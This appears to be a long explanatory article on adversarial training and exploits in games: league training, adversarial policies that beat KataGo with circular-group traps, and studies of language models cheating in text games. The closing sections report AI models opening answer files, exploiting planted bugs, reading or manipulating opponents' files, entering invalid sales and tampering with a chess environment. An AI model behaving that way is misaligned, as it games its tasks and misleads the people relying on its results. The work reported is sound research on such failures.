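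The main agent from the new league won 80% of 1,000 duels against the main agent whose exploiters were rewarded only for winning. It won 70% and 66% against the other two. Each main agent came from the best run of its method, and they played only one another. The results show that the new league's agent was stronger than the other three, but nobody trained a new exploiter against any of the four to measure how much it could lose.

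Huang and colleagues (2023) modified AlphaStar's league training to build ROA-Star, described in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*. They gave each exploiter a goal to pursue instead of letting it look for any way to win, and they report that this made exploiters much better at finding weaknesses. They also trained agents to model the opponent during the game and react when its strategy changes. They describe ROA-Star as superhuman and say it needed orders of magnitude less computation than AlphaStar.

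A mixture of opponents can help even in small experiments. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a popular test in which a team of agents fights a scripted enemy. *SMAC-Hard* (2024) reports that the standard enemy plays with too little variety, so agents learn to exploit its unintended weaknesses. To fix this, it lets the enemy use a mixture of scripts, and it also supports self-play.

### Opponents written by language models

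A language model can write an opponent as a program, which avoids training a neural network. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in the PSRO loop. In step 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the rules of the game and either the current opponents' code or a description of how they play, then writes a program to beat them. The loop runs for 20 rounds. In the simplest version, the model writes one program per round. In another, it revises a losing program up to ten times. In the most elaborate, a system called AlphaEvolve generates many variants and selects among them.

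The researchers tested the method in 100-hand matches of Leduc hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck. One opponent played a near-equilibrium strategy, another always called, and the third always folded when it could. The table gives the average winnings per match and the loss against the opponent that did best.

| Method | Average winnings | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | 49.3 | 4.4 |
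| Up to ten revisions | 43.8 | 9.8 |
| One attempt | 40.4 | 19.6 |
| Neural networks (standard PSRO) | 13.3 | 58.4 |
| Near-equilibrium program | 39.8 | 0.0 |

Better searches for a best response led to higher winnings and smaller losses. The AlphaEvolve programs won 110 per match from the opponent that always calls, while the near-equilibrium program won 62. However, the AlphaEvolve programs may still be exploitable. Their largest loss, 4.4, was to the near-equilibrium program, which does not try to exploit its opponents. A best response could win more from them, but Hennes and colleagues did not compute one.

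The researchers used 43 bots from old competitions as test opponents in rock-paper-scissors, with 1,000 throws per match. When the model was given the opponents' code and revised its programs, it won by an average of 160 points, and its worst result was a loss by 38. With no information about its opponents, it still won by 135 on average, but one bot beat it by 614. The researchers acknowledge that the model's training data probably included rock-paper-scissors strategies, so it may do less well in an unfamiliar game.

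A developer can also read these programs. The best poker program estimates how often its opponent folds and uses this estimate to decide whether to raise. Against an opponent that always folds, it raises with any cards. A developer can see this in the code and ask what would happen if an opponent folded often at first and then stopped. Finding the same behavior in a neural network would usually take many test games.

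*Digital Red Queen* (2026) applies a similar idea to Core War, a game in which small programs try to destroy one another in a computer's memory. Language models write the programs, and each new one has to compete with all the earlier winners. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) points out that self-play methods like this one are limited because they look for the most robust player, not for every way to beat a given opponent. A developer who wants a list of weaknesses to repair needs a different search, such as the one for NHL 26 that gave no reward for repeating an earlier type of goal.

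The PSRO loop also needs many games to train each new policy and to fill in the table of results. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) and *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) both aim to reduce the number of games needed. For programs written by language models, Hennes and colleagues see a different obstacle in games as large as StarCraft. The model has to take in the game state and its opponents' strategies at once, which they considered a substantial engineering problem for the models of the time.

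## Weaknesses that remain in superhuman Go programs

Unlike AlphaStar's exploiters, an adversarial policy trains against a single frozen opponent, which does not adapt to its attacks. Such a policy often plays badly against other opponents. The clearest examples come from Go, where adversarial policies have beaten programs far stronger than any human player.

### Robots that win by lying down

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues tested the idea on simulated robots. In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. Others were a football penalty and sumo wrestling. Another team had already trained players for these games by self-play against older versions of their opponents, for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze one player, the victim, and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, less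 than 3% as long. They rewarded this adversary only for winning and gave it no access to the victim's network.

The ordinary blocker beat the runner in 47% of games, while the adversary won 86% without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground and lay in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without any contact.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner by replacing the runner's information about its opponent's position with a fixed, typical starting position. The runner then did worse against the ordinary blocker, which won 78% of games, but the runner now won 99% of games against the adversary. The adversary had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner observed, not by getting in its way.

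A blocker that moved at random or didn't move at all won less than 1% of games, so an unfamiliar opponent was not enough to make the runner fail. The adversary must have learned particular positions that disrupt the runner.

The method worked less well in sumo, where a player that falls over loses. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, and in 88% of games one victim fell over while trying to tackle it. The adversary did worse than ordinary opponents against two other victims, and it also did badly when the wrestlers had four legs. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a four-legged body gives the adversary fewer joint positions with which to confuse its victim, though such wrestlers may also be harder to topple.

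Training the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker, while one trained against both kept most of its skill. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the two retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the original. But the new adversaries lay in the runner's path and tripped it, so the retraining may have fixed the original weakness.

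These robots were clumsy compared with people, and a more capable program might not have such weaknesses. Go offered a way to test this.

### How the attack on KataGo works

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Given a position, KataGo's neural network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. KataGo uses these to search possible continuations, and the number of visits measures how much it searches before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that without search KataGo plays like a weak professional, and that with more than 128 visits it plays better than any human.

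The attackers could run any position through KataGo's network, but they didn't use the network's weights. Their adversary was a much smaller network that started with random weights and trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, rather than from both sides' moves as in self-play, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it.

The adversary also searched before each move. A normal Go program assumes during its search that the opponent will choose moves as it would itself. That would be a poor prediction of KataGo's replies, so whenever it was KataGo's turn in the search, the adversary drew a move from KataGo's own network. On its own turns it explored the move $c$ with the highest value of

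$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N-1}}{1+n_c}$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average estimated value of the positions searched after $c$, and $\pi(c)$ is the probability that the adversary's network assigns to $c$. $N$ is the number of positions searched so far from the current one, and $n_c$ is the number of those that follow $c$. Both counts exclude unfinished positions where KataGo is to move. The constant $\alpha$ controls how much the search explores. The two terms serve the same purposes as those in UAlbertaBot's UCB1 formula.

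The adversary's search treats KataGo as if it played without searching. The attackers could have run KataGo's full search for each of its replies, but that would multiply the computation by KataGo's number of visits. If the adversary uses 600 visits and KataGo uses 4,096, a single move could need more than 2 million visits.

Wang and colleagues started the adversary against an early, weak version of KataGo so that it would have some wins to learn from. They switched to a stronger version whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold. After it reached the latest version, they gradually raised KataGo's search from none to 131,072 visits.

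### The passing attack and the scoring dispute

The first adversary trained only against versions of KataGo that did not search. It used 0.13% as much computation for training as KataGo had, and won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the latest of these versions.

A game of Go ends when both players pass in turn. The adversary secured one corner and left scattered stones across the rest of the board, which KataGo otherwise controlled. KataGo then passed, the adversary passed too, and the adversary won on points.

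The result depended on the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues used the Tromp-Taylor rules, which are common in computer Go. Under these rules, an empty area counts for a player only if it borders no enemy stones, so a few hopeless stones can keep a large territory from counting until the opponent captures them. Human players usually agree at the end of a game which stones are dead and remove them before counting. KataGo would have won easily under that convention.

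One can therefore object that KataGo's pass was sensible and the adversary won on a technicality. Some people suspected that KataGo passed because it was set to behave like a considerate human player, but Wang and colleagues reply that they had turned those settings off. KataGo's network also receives the scoring rules as an input, and its developer estimated that between a few percent and 20% of its training data used essentially these rules. After KataGo's last move, the network predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, but KataGo was about to lose by 86.

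KataGo made a serious error under the rules it had been given, and its own prediction shows that it misjudged the score. But the error is weak evidence about its skill at surrounding and capturing stones, which is most of what people mean by playing Go well. The attack also depended on KataGo searching very little. The attack's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo used 8 visits, and it no longer worked at 32.

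To stop this attack, Wang and colleagues changed KataGo's code so that it could pass only when its remaining legal moves were all inside its own secure territory. The adversary then lost all 1,600 test games. But the change created another weakness. In some positions, whichever player moves first in a certain area loses stones, so the right choice is to pass. Another adversary learned to set up such positions against the modified program, which could not pass.

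### The circular group

Wang and colleagues then trained an adversary against the modified KataGo. This adversary won by a method that did not depend on passing and also worked against the original program.

In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The new attack leads KataGo to build a ring-shaped group and then captures the whole group.

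In one game analysed by Wang and colleagues, KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opened with poor moves, and KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began to build a small square group in one quarter of the board. Most players would have considered this group dead. KataGo surrounded it, and the surrounding stones eventually joined into a ring.

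From move 74 the adversary built a second wall around the outside of the ring. This took more than 100 moves, and KataGo had many chances to break out. Even a player with only a few months' experience might have found a move that saved the ring. At move 189 the adversary closed the last way out, and KataGo could no longer save its stones or win the game.

In games like this, KataGo usually puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The adversary won most games even when KataGo searched far more than it normally would.

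| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary won most of its games against KataGo even at 10 million visits, a setting at which KataGo needs more than an hour per move on a fast home computer. This result comes from only 50 games, so the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

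Training the adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days, measured on V100 graphics processors. This was less than 14% of the 15,881 GPU-days that Wang and colleagues estimated for training KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, a later study by Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), raised the KataGo estimate to 21,681 GPU-days, which lowers the share to about 10%. An earlier version of the adversary, with about half the training, had already won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits.

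### Amateurs on both sides

The adversary is a weak player. One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat it in two games, by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 points as White. It also played over 2,300 games against the public on a Go website and earned a novice's rank. The novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the novice. This is the same kind of cycle as rush, economy and defence in the invented strategy game.

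People can also use the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Playing without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the website, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would be expected to beat any opponent. Other players have since used the method against KataGo and four other strong programs.

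The trained adversary won less often against programs it had not been trained against. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs trained by self-play. Its search used KataGo's network to predict their moves, so its predictions were often wrong. A novice would normally win none of these games, so the few wins suggest that the programs share the weakness. Pelrine's results are stronger evidence because he could adapt the attack to each opponent. He beat Leela Zero when it used 100,000 visits per move.

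### Whether more search would help

More search makes the attack harder. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each where it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten.

Those games came from an earlier version of the adversary. The final version, which had trained against much deeper search, set longer traps. When KataGo played it with 10 million visits, its last chance to save the ring came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. A program has to search further ahead to detect a longer trap, and the number of possible continuations grows quickly with each extra move. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo 1 billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with 1 million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

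### Three repairs

David Wu, KataGo's main developer, began to fix the weakness in December 2022. He added hand-picked positions with circular groups to KataGo's training, so that about 0.08% of its self-play games started from one of these positions. Some positions differed only in how many liberties the circular group had. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against KataGo when KataGo used search. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits, still by capturing circular groups.

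Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and tried two other repairs: training KataGo and the adversary in turns, and replacing the type of neural network. The table shows the main attacks they trained against each repaired program. The training compute listed for each attack includes any earlier training it built on.

| Program attacked | Attack | Cost relative to the program's training | Attack's win rate |
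|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% at 512 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Circular group | 13% | 65% at 4,096, 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger circular group | 9% | 75% at 4,096, 56% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Circular group with a small centre | 26% | 59% at 4,096, 42% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Circular group with many loose stones | 5% | 81% at 512, 4% at 4,096 |
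| Vision transformer | Circular group | 467% | 78% at 65,536 |

### The gift attack

The gift attack was new because it didn't use a ring. The adversary set up a position in which KataGo needlessly added a stone beside one of its own, which let the adversary capture two stones. KataGo could normally take one stone back, but here that would have repeated an earlier position of the whole board, which the superko rule forbids. Because KataGo couldn't recapture, an adversary group that had seemed dead survived.

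KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. The gift would have been pointless even without the rule. With 512 visits, KataGo played well above human level but lost 91% of games to this attack. The attack's win rate fell sharply when KataGo searched more. Pelrine copied the attack successfully when KataGo used a single visit, but failed when it used 256 or 512 visits.

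While training for this attack, the adversary also learned to stall. Tseng and colleagues had limited training games to 900 moves and scored unfinished games as they stood, and the adversary began dragging many games out to the limit. The researchers worried that it would learn to stop in positions that looked winning but would lose if play continued. They therefore counted unfinished games as losses, which cut the share of games left unfinished from 59% to 22%. They then penalized unfinished games more heavily than the worst ordinary defeat, and the stalling stopped.

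In February 2024 Wu added positions from the gift attack and the latest circular attack to KataGo's training. By May the gift attack won none of 200 games against KataGo, and the circular attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary that captures a larger, longer ring. A person could copy it more easily than the previous circular attack, which had taken Pelrine more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. With the larger ring, he beat the December 2023 version of KataGo on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

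### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-picked positions cover only known attacks. For their second repair, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo and training the adversary. In each round, they trained KataGo until its results against the latest frozen adversary stopped improving. About 18% of its games were against the adversary, and the rest were self-play to preserve its skill in normal play. Then they froze KataGo and trained the adversary against it. Unlike AlphaStar's league, this method used only one adversary at a time.

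In every round, KataGo using 256 visits soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training with. It still beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. But it didn't learn a general defence. The adversaries varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it, and KataGo had to learn to counter each new variation. A person who knows how to stop one version can almost certainly stop them all.

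After the ninth round, the researchers trained the adversary again, and it beat the final program. They also trained a separate adversary that had never played against the versions from earlier rounds, and it too learned to capture rings. It left many of its own stones where KataGo could capture them immediately, then threatened to cut the ring in two. KataGo protected the connection when it should have captured some of the loose stones, and lost the whole ring. The attack rarely worked at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds gave some protection.

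Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues used about 5,100 GPU-days on the adversaries and only about 280 on KataGo's defence. Defending against a known attack takes much less compute than finding new attacks to train on. A faster way to find varied attacks might therefore make this repair work much better. The repair also made KataGo slightly weaker in ordinary play. The original version won 66% of its games against the final repaired version at 4,096 visits.

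### A different kind of network

KataGo and other strong Go programs used convolutional networks, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. Information therefore usually needs many layers to travel around a large group. A vision transformer divides the board into small patches, and each layer can combine information from all of them. If convolution caused the weakness, a transformer might not have it.

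Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch to play Go by self-play. They estimate that it reached the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits. At a higher visit count, it won two of three games against professionals.

The transformer was still vulnerable to the adversary trained on KataGo, which won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits without further training and 78% at 65,536 visits after more training. The attack used 467% as much compute as the transformer's training, a figure that looks high because the transformer had trained for only 563 GPU-days. The additional training for the attack took 409 GPU-days. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a ring attack, which he found the easiest of the attacks he copied.

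The three repairs made attacks harder but did not meet a standard that Tseng and colleagues call human robustness. A program fails this standard if a person of ordinary skill could take over at the right moment and reliably avoid a loss that the program would suffer. In the circular attacks, the person would only need to capture the adversary's stones inside the ring in time.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

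In May 2024, KataGo's training project released the first of a larger series of networks, which it expected to be much stronger. Tseng and colleagues did not test this series because their software would have needed changes to run it. The project released version 1.16.0 of KataGo in April 2025 and was still publishing updates in May 2026, including KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026). A page for KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* lists version 1.18.1 as the latest. KataGo can now also use transformer networks.

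No one appears to have published an attempt to train a new adversary against the networks from 2025 or 2026. These networks may resist the older attacks, since KataGo's training has included positions from them. But the versions from May 2023, December 2023 and May 2024 also resisted older attacks, and each lost to an adversary trained against it. So a larger network and another two years of ordinary training are not good evidence that the weakness is gone.

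### Why the programs misjudge rings

Wu suggested that the network counts liberties more than once. If each stone in a group passed a running count of liberties to the next stone, the count would stop at the end of a row. In a ring with four liberties, it could go around again and become 8, then 12, if nothing marked where it started. The program would then treat a ring about to be captured as having plenty of liberties.

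Some evidence fits this idea. Tseng and colleagues built a position on an 11 by 11 board in which Black was winning but the transformer, using 512 visits, gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. Changing one stone broke the ring and lowered the estimate to 1.7%. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity in pairs of positions that differed only in whether a ring was complete. In layer 26 of the network, the largest differences were in two or three of 256 channels (a channel is a set of values covering the whole board). Training on Wu's positions changed the same channels. This shows that the network responds to the ring itself, but not that these channels count liberties. The error may also begin in an earlier layer.

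Wu also suggested that convolution might lead the network to learn a local method for judging groups that fails on large ones. The transformer's defeat is good evidence that the weakness doesn't require convolution. It doesn't rule out double counting, because a transformer could learn a similar faulty method. Tseng and colleagues accept that a much deeper transformer might do better, but they think a slightly deeper one would not, since theirs already failed on small boards. They mention a hybrid of the two network types that handled circular positions better but remained vulnerable.

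A third explanation is self-play. Large rings are rare in normal games, and a program playing against itself is unlikely to set such traps if it has not already learned that they work. The network can then use a rule that is right for almost every group in its games and never learn the exception. The history of a difficult opening called the Flying Dagger supports this. Early versions of KataGo played it badly until Wu added positions by hand. Tseng and colleagues did not give their transformer these positions, and it lost one of its games against a professional after misplaying the same opening.

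Self-play also explains why a stronger program can be easier to trap. Wang and colleagues noticed that a very early version of KataGo often made unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of these happened to save a threatened group. A stronger program makes fewer extra moves to defend groups it evaluates as safe, so it is less likely to save one by accident when that evaluation is wrong. As the transformer's play improved, it likewise became more vulnerable to the original adversary.

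But a lack of examples can't be the whole explanation. KataGo played many games against ring-building adversaries during the nine rounds, and it still failed when the ring changed slightly. Either the training did not include enough variety, or networks of this kind don't easily learn a general rule about rings. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause but don't rule out a broader problem with deep learning. Researchers could test this by training an equally strong Go program with a league or PSRO and attacking it with the same method. If it resisted new adversaries, that would point to self-play as the cause, but if it failed in the same way, the problem would more likely lie in how these networks learn.

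## Language models that are given a game and a computer

The agents in the earlier sections could only make moves in a game. Researchers now often test language models on a computer where the models can also open files and run commands between moves, so a shortcut can lie outside the game, for instance in a file that contains the solution. A model may also find a shortcut without practice. The hide-and-seek agents played about 380 million games before they learned to surf, but a language model that reads a game's code can spot a faulty rule and exploit it on its next move.

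### Planted shortcuts

Lists of anecdotes don't show how often language models cheat. Researchers can search transcripts for cheating, but people do this slowly and other language models do it unreliably. Amit Roth and colleagues avoided the problem by planting the shortcuts themselves. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* describes their test, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, which has 21 text games such as Wordle, sudoku, Battleship and haggling over a used car. Each game comes with a small imitation file system, which the model can search without using up a turn.

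Unlike the accidental errors in Q\*bert or hide-and-seek, these shortcuts are deliberate, and there are four kinds:

- a file that contains the answer to the puzzle
- a bug in the game's code, which the model can read
- a file with the opponent's private instructions
- a file whose contents the game shows to the opponent, so that the model can plant messages in it

The first two appear in single-player games and the others in two-player games. A monitoring program checks every command and move against fixed rules, such as whether the model has opened the answer file, so nobody has to infer intent.

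In the main test, a run consists of three games in a row, and the model remembers the earlier ones. A run counts as a hack if the model uses a planted shortcut in at least one of its games. If $H_n$ is 1 when this happens in game $n$ and 0 otherwise, the hack rate is

$$P(H_1 + H_2 + H_3 \ge 1)$$

A model that cheated in 10% of games, independently each time, would therefore have a hack rate of 27%. Roth and colleagues tested 12 models, with five runs for each game and type of shortcut. The table gives the hack rates in percent.

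| Model | Answer file | Planted bug | Reading opponent's instructions | Writing to opponent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 28 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 8.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 11 | 44 | 0 | 0 | 13.8 |
| o3 | 29.1 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 16.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.8 | 40 | 31.4 | 2.9 | 19.0 |
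| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2 | 8 | 34.3 | 31.4 | 20.2 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 12 | 50 | 28.6 | 0 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5-Codex | 23.6 | 40 | 26.5 | 2.9 | 23.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 10 | 28 | 60 | 5.7 | 25.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3 | 32 | 25.7 | 0 | 28.5 |
| All models | 12.7 | 34.8 | 17.5 | 3.8 | 17.2 |

The average hack rate was 17.2%. Models exploited planted bugs most often, in 34.8% of runs. The bug figures come from only five games, or about 25 runs per model, so a single run changes a model's rate by about four percentage points.

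The ranking depends heavily on which shortcuts the games offer. Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited planted bugs less than any other model but was by far the most likely to write to its opponent. GPT-5.4 never opened an answer file, yet it used a bug in more than a quarter of runs. A different selection of games could easily reverse the order of two models, so the average is a poor measure of a model's honesty.

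A low rate may also mean that a model didn't find the shortcut. In a separate Wordle experiment, Roth and colleagues hid the answer file in places that were progressively harder to find. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 opened it in all 30 runs when their instructions gave its location, and in none when they had to look for it. The other three models in this experiment also cheated less as the file became harder to find. Gemma 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had nearly the same average hack rate, but in the games where they didn't cheat, Gemma won 40%, the lowest of any model, and Claude won 58%, the highest.

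All 12 models were available by May 2026. Hack rates differ so much, even between models from the same company, that these figures are a poor guide to the rates of later releases.

### Difficulty, prohibitions and earlier cheating

Roth and colleagues made three puzzles harder in five steps for five of the models, for example by cutting the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two. For most models and puzzles, the hack rate rose with difficulty, though each combination had only ten runs. A player with two guesses will almost always lose at Wordle playing fairly, so the shortcut is worth more.

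The researchers also varied the instructions, telling the models only to win, to win and follow the rules, or to win without any hacks or unintended behaviour. Every model cheated less as the wording became stricter, but some cheating remained even under the explicit ban. Threats made little difference, though Claude and Gemini cheated somewhat less when threatened with replacement if they lost, which Roth and colleagues call counterintuitive.

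In a third experiment, models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier ones. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 never opened the answer file. The other three models often took several games to find it, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. Roth and colleagues describe hacking as addictive.

That may be too strong. Once a model has located the answer file, it can cheat again with almost no effort. The runs with one hack are also the runs in which the model was already more likely to cheat. A better test of whether cheating changes later behaviour would compare these models with others that had located the file without opening it.

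### A hint for sale

A test that lets a model choose only between cheating and losing can't show whether the model would have preferred to win honestly. In a two-week research project, Gerson and Aditya added an honest option to a demonstration by the group Palisade Research in which a model tampered with its environment to beat a chess program.

Their simpler game was tic-tac-toe on a 6 by 6 board. The model played against a perfect opponent and needed four in a row to win. A win added 10 points, and a draw or loss subtracted 1. During the game, the model could buy the best next move at a price that Gerson and Aditya varied. Before the scored game, they had the model read the game's code, so that it could notice any weakness, and play a practice game to learn how strong the opponent was.

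A win with one hint is worth 7 points if the hint deducts 3 points, but −1, the same as a loss, if it deducts 11. Gerson and Aditya ran each model 20 times at each deduction and recorded whether it first bought a hint or tried to cheat. In both tic-tac-toe and chess, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro shifted from hints to cheating as the deduction rose, and at 11 points they almost never bought a hint. GPT-5 was the most likely to choose a hint over cheating in both games, and Gemini 3 Pro was the least likely.

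These samples are small, so a model that cheats in 10 of 20 runs could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from 30% to 70%. The steady change across prices is better evidence than any single figure.

A model that only maximized points would have cheated however few points a hint deducted, because a successful cheat earns the full 10. All three models took hints when the deduction was small, so something other than points must have affected their choices. Gerson and Aditya suggest a bias against cheating, but uncertainty about whether the cheat would work could have the same effect. Three weaker models often took hints even when the deduction was 11 points, which makes their choices hard to interpret.

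When Gerson and Aditya removed the hint, each model cheated either almost always or almost never, and the results no longer showed the ranking of the three models. A test without an honest alternative would not have shown the difference between the models.

Both o3 and GPT-5 cheated more after losing the practice game than after winning it. The effect mostly disappeared when Gerson and Aditya merely told o3 that it had lost.

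Gerson and Aditya also looked for the point in a run at which o3 became likely to cheat. They restarted the run 20 times from just before each action and 20 times from just after it, then compared the outcomes. In the four runs they examined, whether o3 cheated depended largely on whether it tried to read the opponent's code or went straight to the practice game. Trying to read the code made cheating more likely, even though the attempt failed and gave o3 no useful information. They found no similar pattern for GPT-5.

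### The effect of reasoning training

One likely cause of this behaviour is the training that teaches models to reason. During this training, the model works through mathematics and programming problems at length, and a program rewards answers that pass its checks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models. Each pair had one model from before this training and one from after it.

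Their eight settings were not games. In one, a model recording sales could reach its quota only by entering an invalid sale. In another, one of the tests for a coding problem expected a wrong answer, so a model could pass them all only by deliberately writing code that gave that answer.

The exploit rate rose in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. These are relative increases, so a rise of 170% would take a rate from 10% to 27%. The smallest rise was in a pair whose first model had already trained on reasoning written by other models. On average, the rate rose by 43% in settings without programming and by 301% in settings with programming.

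Some of this increase probably reflects greater ability, because the earlier models had trouble getting far enough in the more complicated tasks to cheat. The rest may have come from training that rewarded similar exploits by mistake, or from long reasoning itself, which may make a model more likely to notice and use a loophole. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not separate these two explanations. When they let six leading models reason for longer, all six exploited the tasks more often, but the error bars overlapped for three of them.

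Forbidding the specific exploit in each setting also lowered the rate for every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose rate was already low. It nearly eliminated invalid sales but had much less effect on programming. A designer can write such a precise ban only after noticing the loophole, so prohibitions will probably work less well in practice.

Allowing models to skip tasks they couldn't do also reduced cheating in some cases. In a setting where models had to summarise a missing article, this option cut exploit rates to below 3% for all models except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%. The option worked less well in the programming settings.

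### Training on a visible reward

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, used a set of small grid games from 2017 to study training more directly. One, Boat Race, is a miniature version of the CoastRunners problem. The agent is meant to complete laps of the track, but it earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction. A hidden score measures how well it does what the designer intended.

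Çağatan and Zhao first tested models that had not trained on the games. GPT-5 mini stepped back and forth across one arrow, which they call reward hacking. But this earned only about 9 points of visible reward on average, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned 24 by completing laps. GPT-5 mini's strategy was therefore bad even by the visible reward, and it seems more like poor play than specification gaming.

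Çağatan and Zhao had also deliberately not told the models the goal. When they told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, still well below the 48 that the Thinking version reached without being told.

Their training experiments are stronger evidence. They trained four smaller Qwen models on the visible reward, using a method that makes several attempts from the same starting point and compares them. If attempt $i$ earns a total reward of $R_i$, its advantage is

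$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if the advantage is negative. Before training, all four models did badly on both scores. After training, the two largest earned about 22 points in Boat Race by going back and forth, but their hidden score ended near 0. Steady laps would have brought the hidden score to about 50.

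The models found the back-and-forth trick at once and never completed a lap, so comparing their attempts could only favour better versions of the trick. Çağatan and Zhao blame the models' initial competence, since a model that quickly finds a nearby reward has less reason to explore. In another grid game with a tempting shortcut, the model still settled on the shortcut when they credited individual steps, asked it to explore or let it remember more of its past moves.

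A good hidden score can also be misleading. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well on a game that measures whether an agent resists being switched off, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the off-switch for an item to collect.

### Whether a model told only to win has misbehaved

Opening the answer file in Wordle is specification gaming, because Roth and colleagues wanted the models to work out the word. It is less clear whether the models did anything wrong. The researchers promised them a reward for winning quickly, gave them access to the user's files and did not forbid them to open any. A person might reasonably conclude that searching the files was allowed. A model may also open a file just to see what it contains, and the monitoring program counts this as a hack even if the model never uses the answer.

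Some models recognised that they were breaking the rules. In its written reasoning, o3 described illegal moves as cheating. In one game of Wordle, Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to use a planted bug because that would break the rules, but then looked for where the program stored the answer. It seems to have thought the rules applied to its guesses but not to the files around the game.

Telling a model not to cheat helps show whether it cheats because it misunderstands what is allowed or because it disregards the rules. Suppose a model cheats in 40% of runs when told only to win and in 10% when told not to cheat. Three-quarters of its cheating may then have come from treating silence as permission, but that doesn't explain the rest. Roth and colleagues found this general pattern in all five models they tested, so ambiguous instructions probably explain some of the cheating but not all.

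How often models used a shortcut also depended on its type. In the two-player games, the files for reading the opponent's instructions and for planting messages were in the same folder, so a model that found one could easily find the other. Yet models read the instructions in 17.5% of runs and planted messages in only 3.8%. They may have been less inclined to manipulate an opponent than to spy on one, or they may have failed to work out how to use the message file.

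It seems fair to blame a model for breaking an explicit ban, and to put more of the blame on the designer when the instructions mention only winning. But a user can't list every file that a model should leave alone. A model that is unsure can at least report how it won, so that nobody thinks it solved a puzzle when it copied the answer.

### Games that the model has never seen

A test of skill should have as few shortcuts as possible. The benchmark *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of 135 puzzle games on a coloured grid. They come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 hidden, and it designed the hidden ones to have little in common with the public ones. In the official test, the model has no files or tools. It sees the grid and replies with a move.

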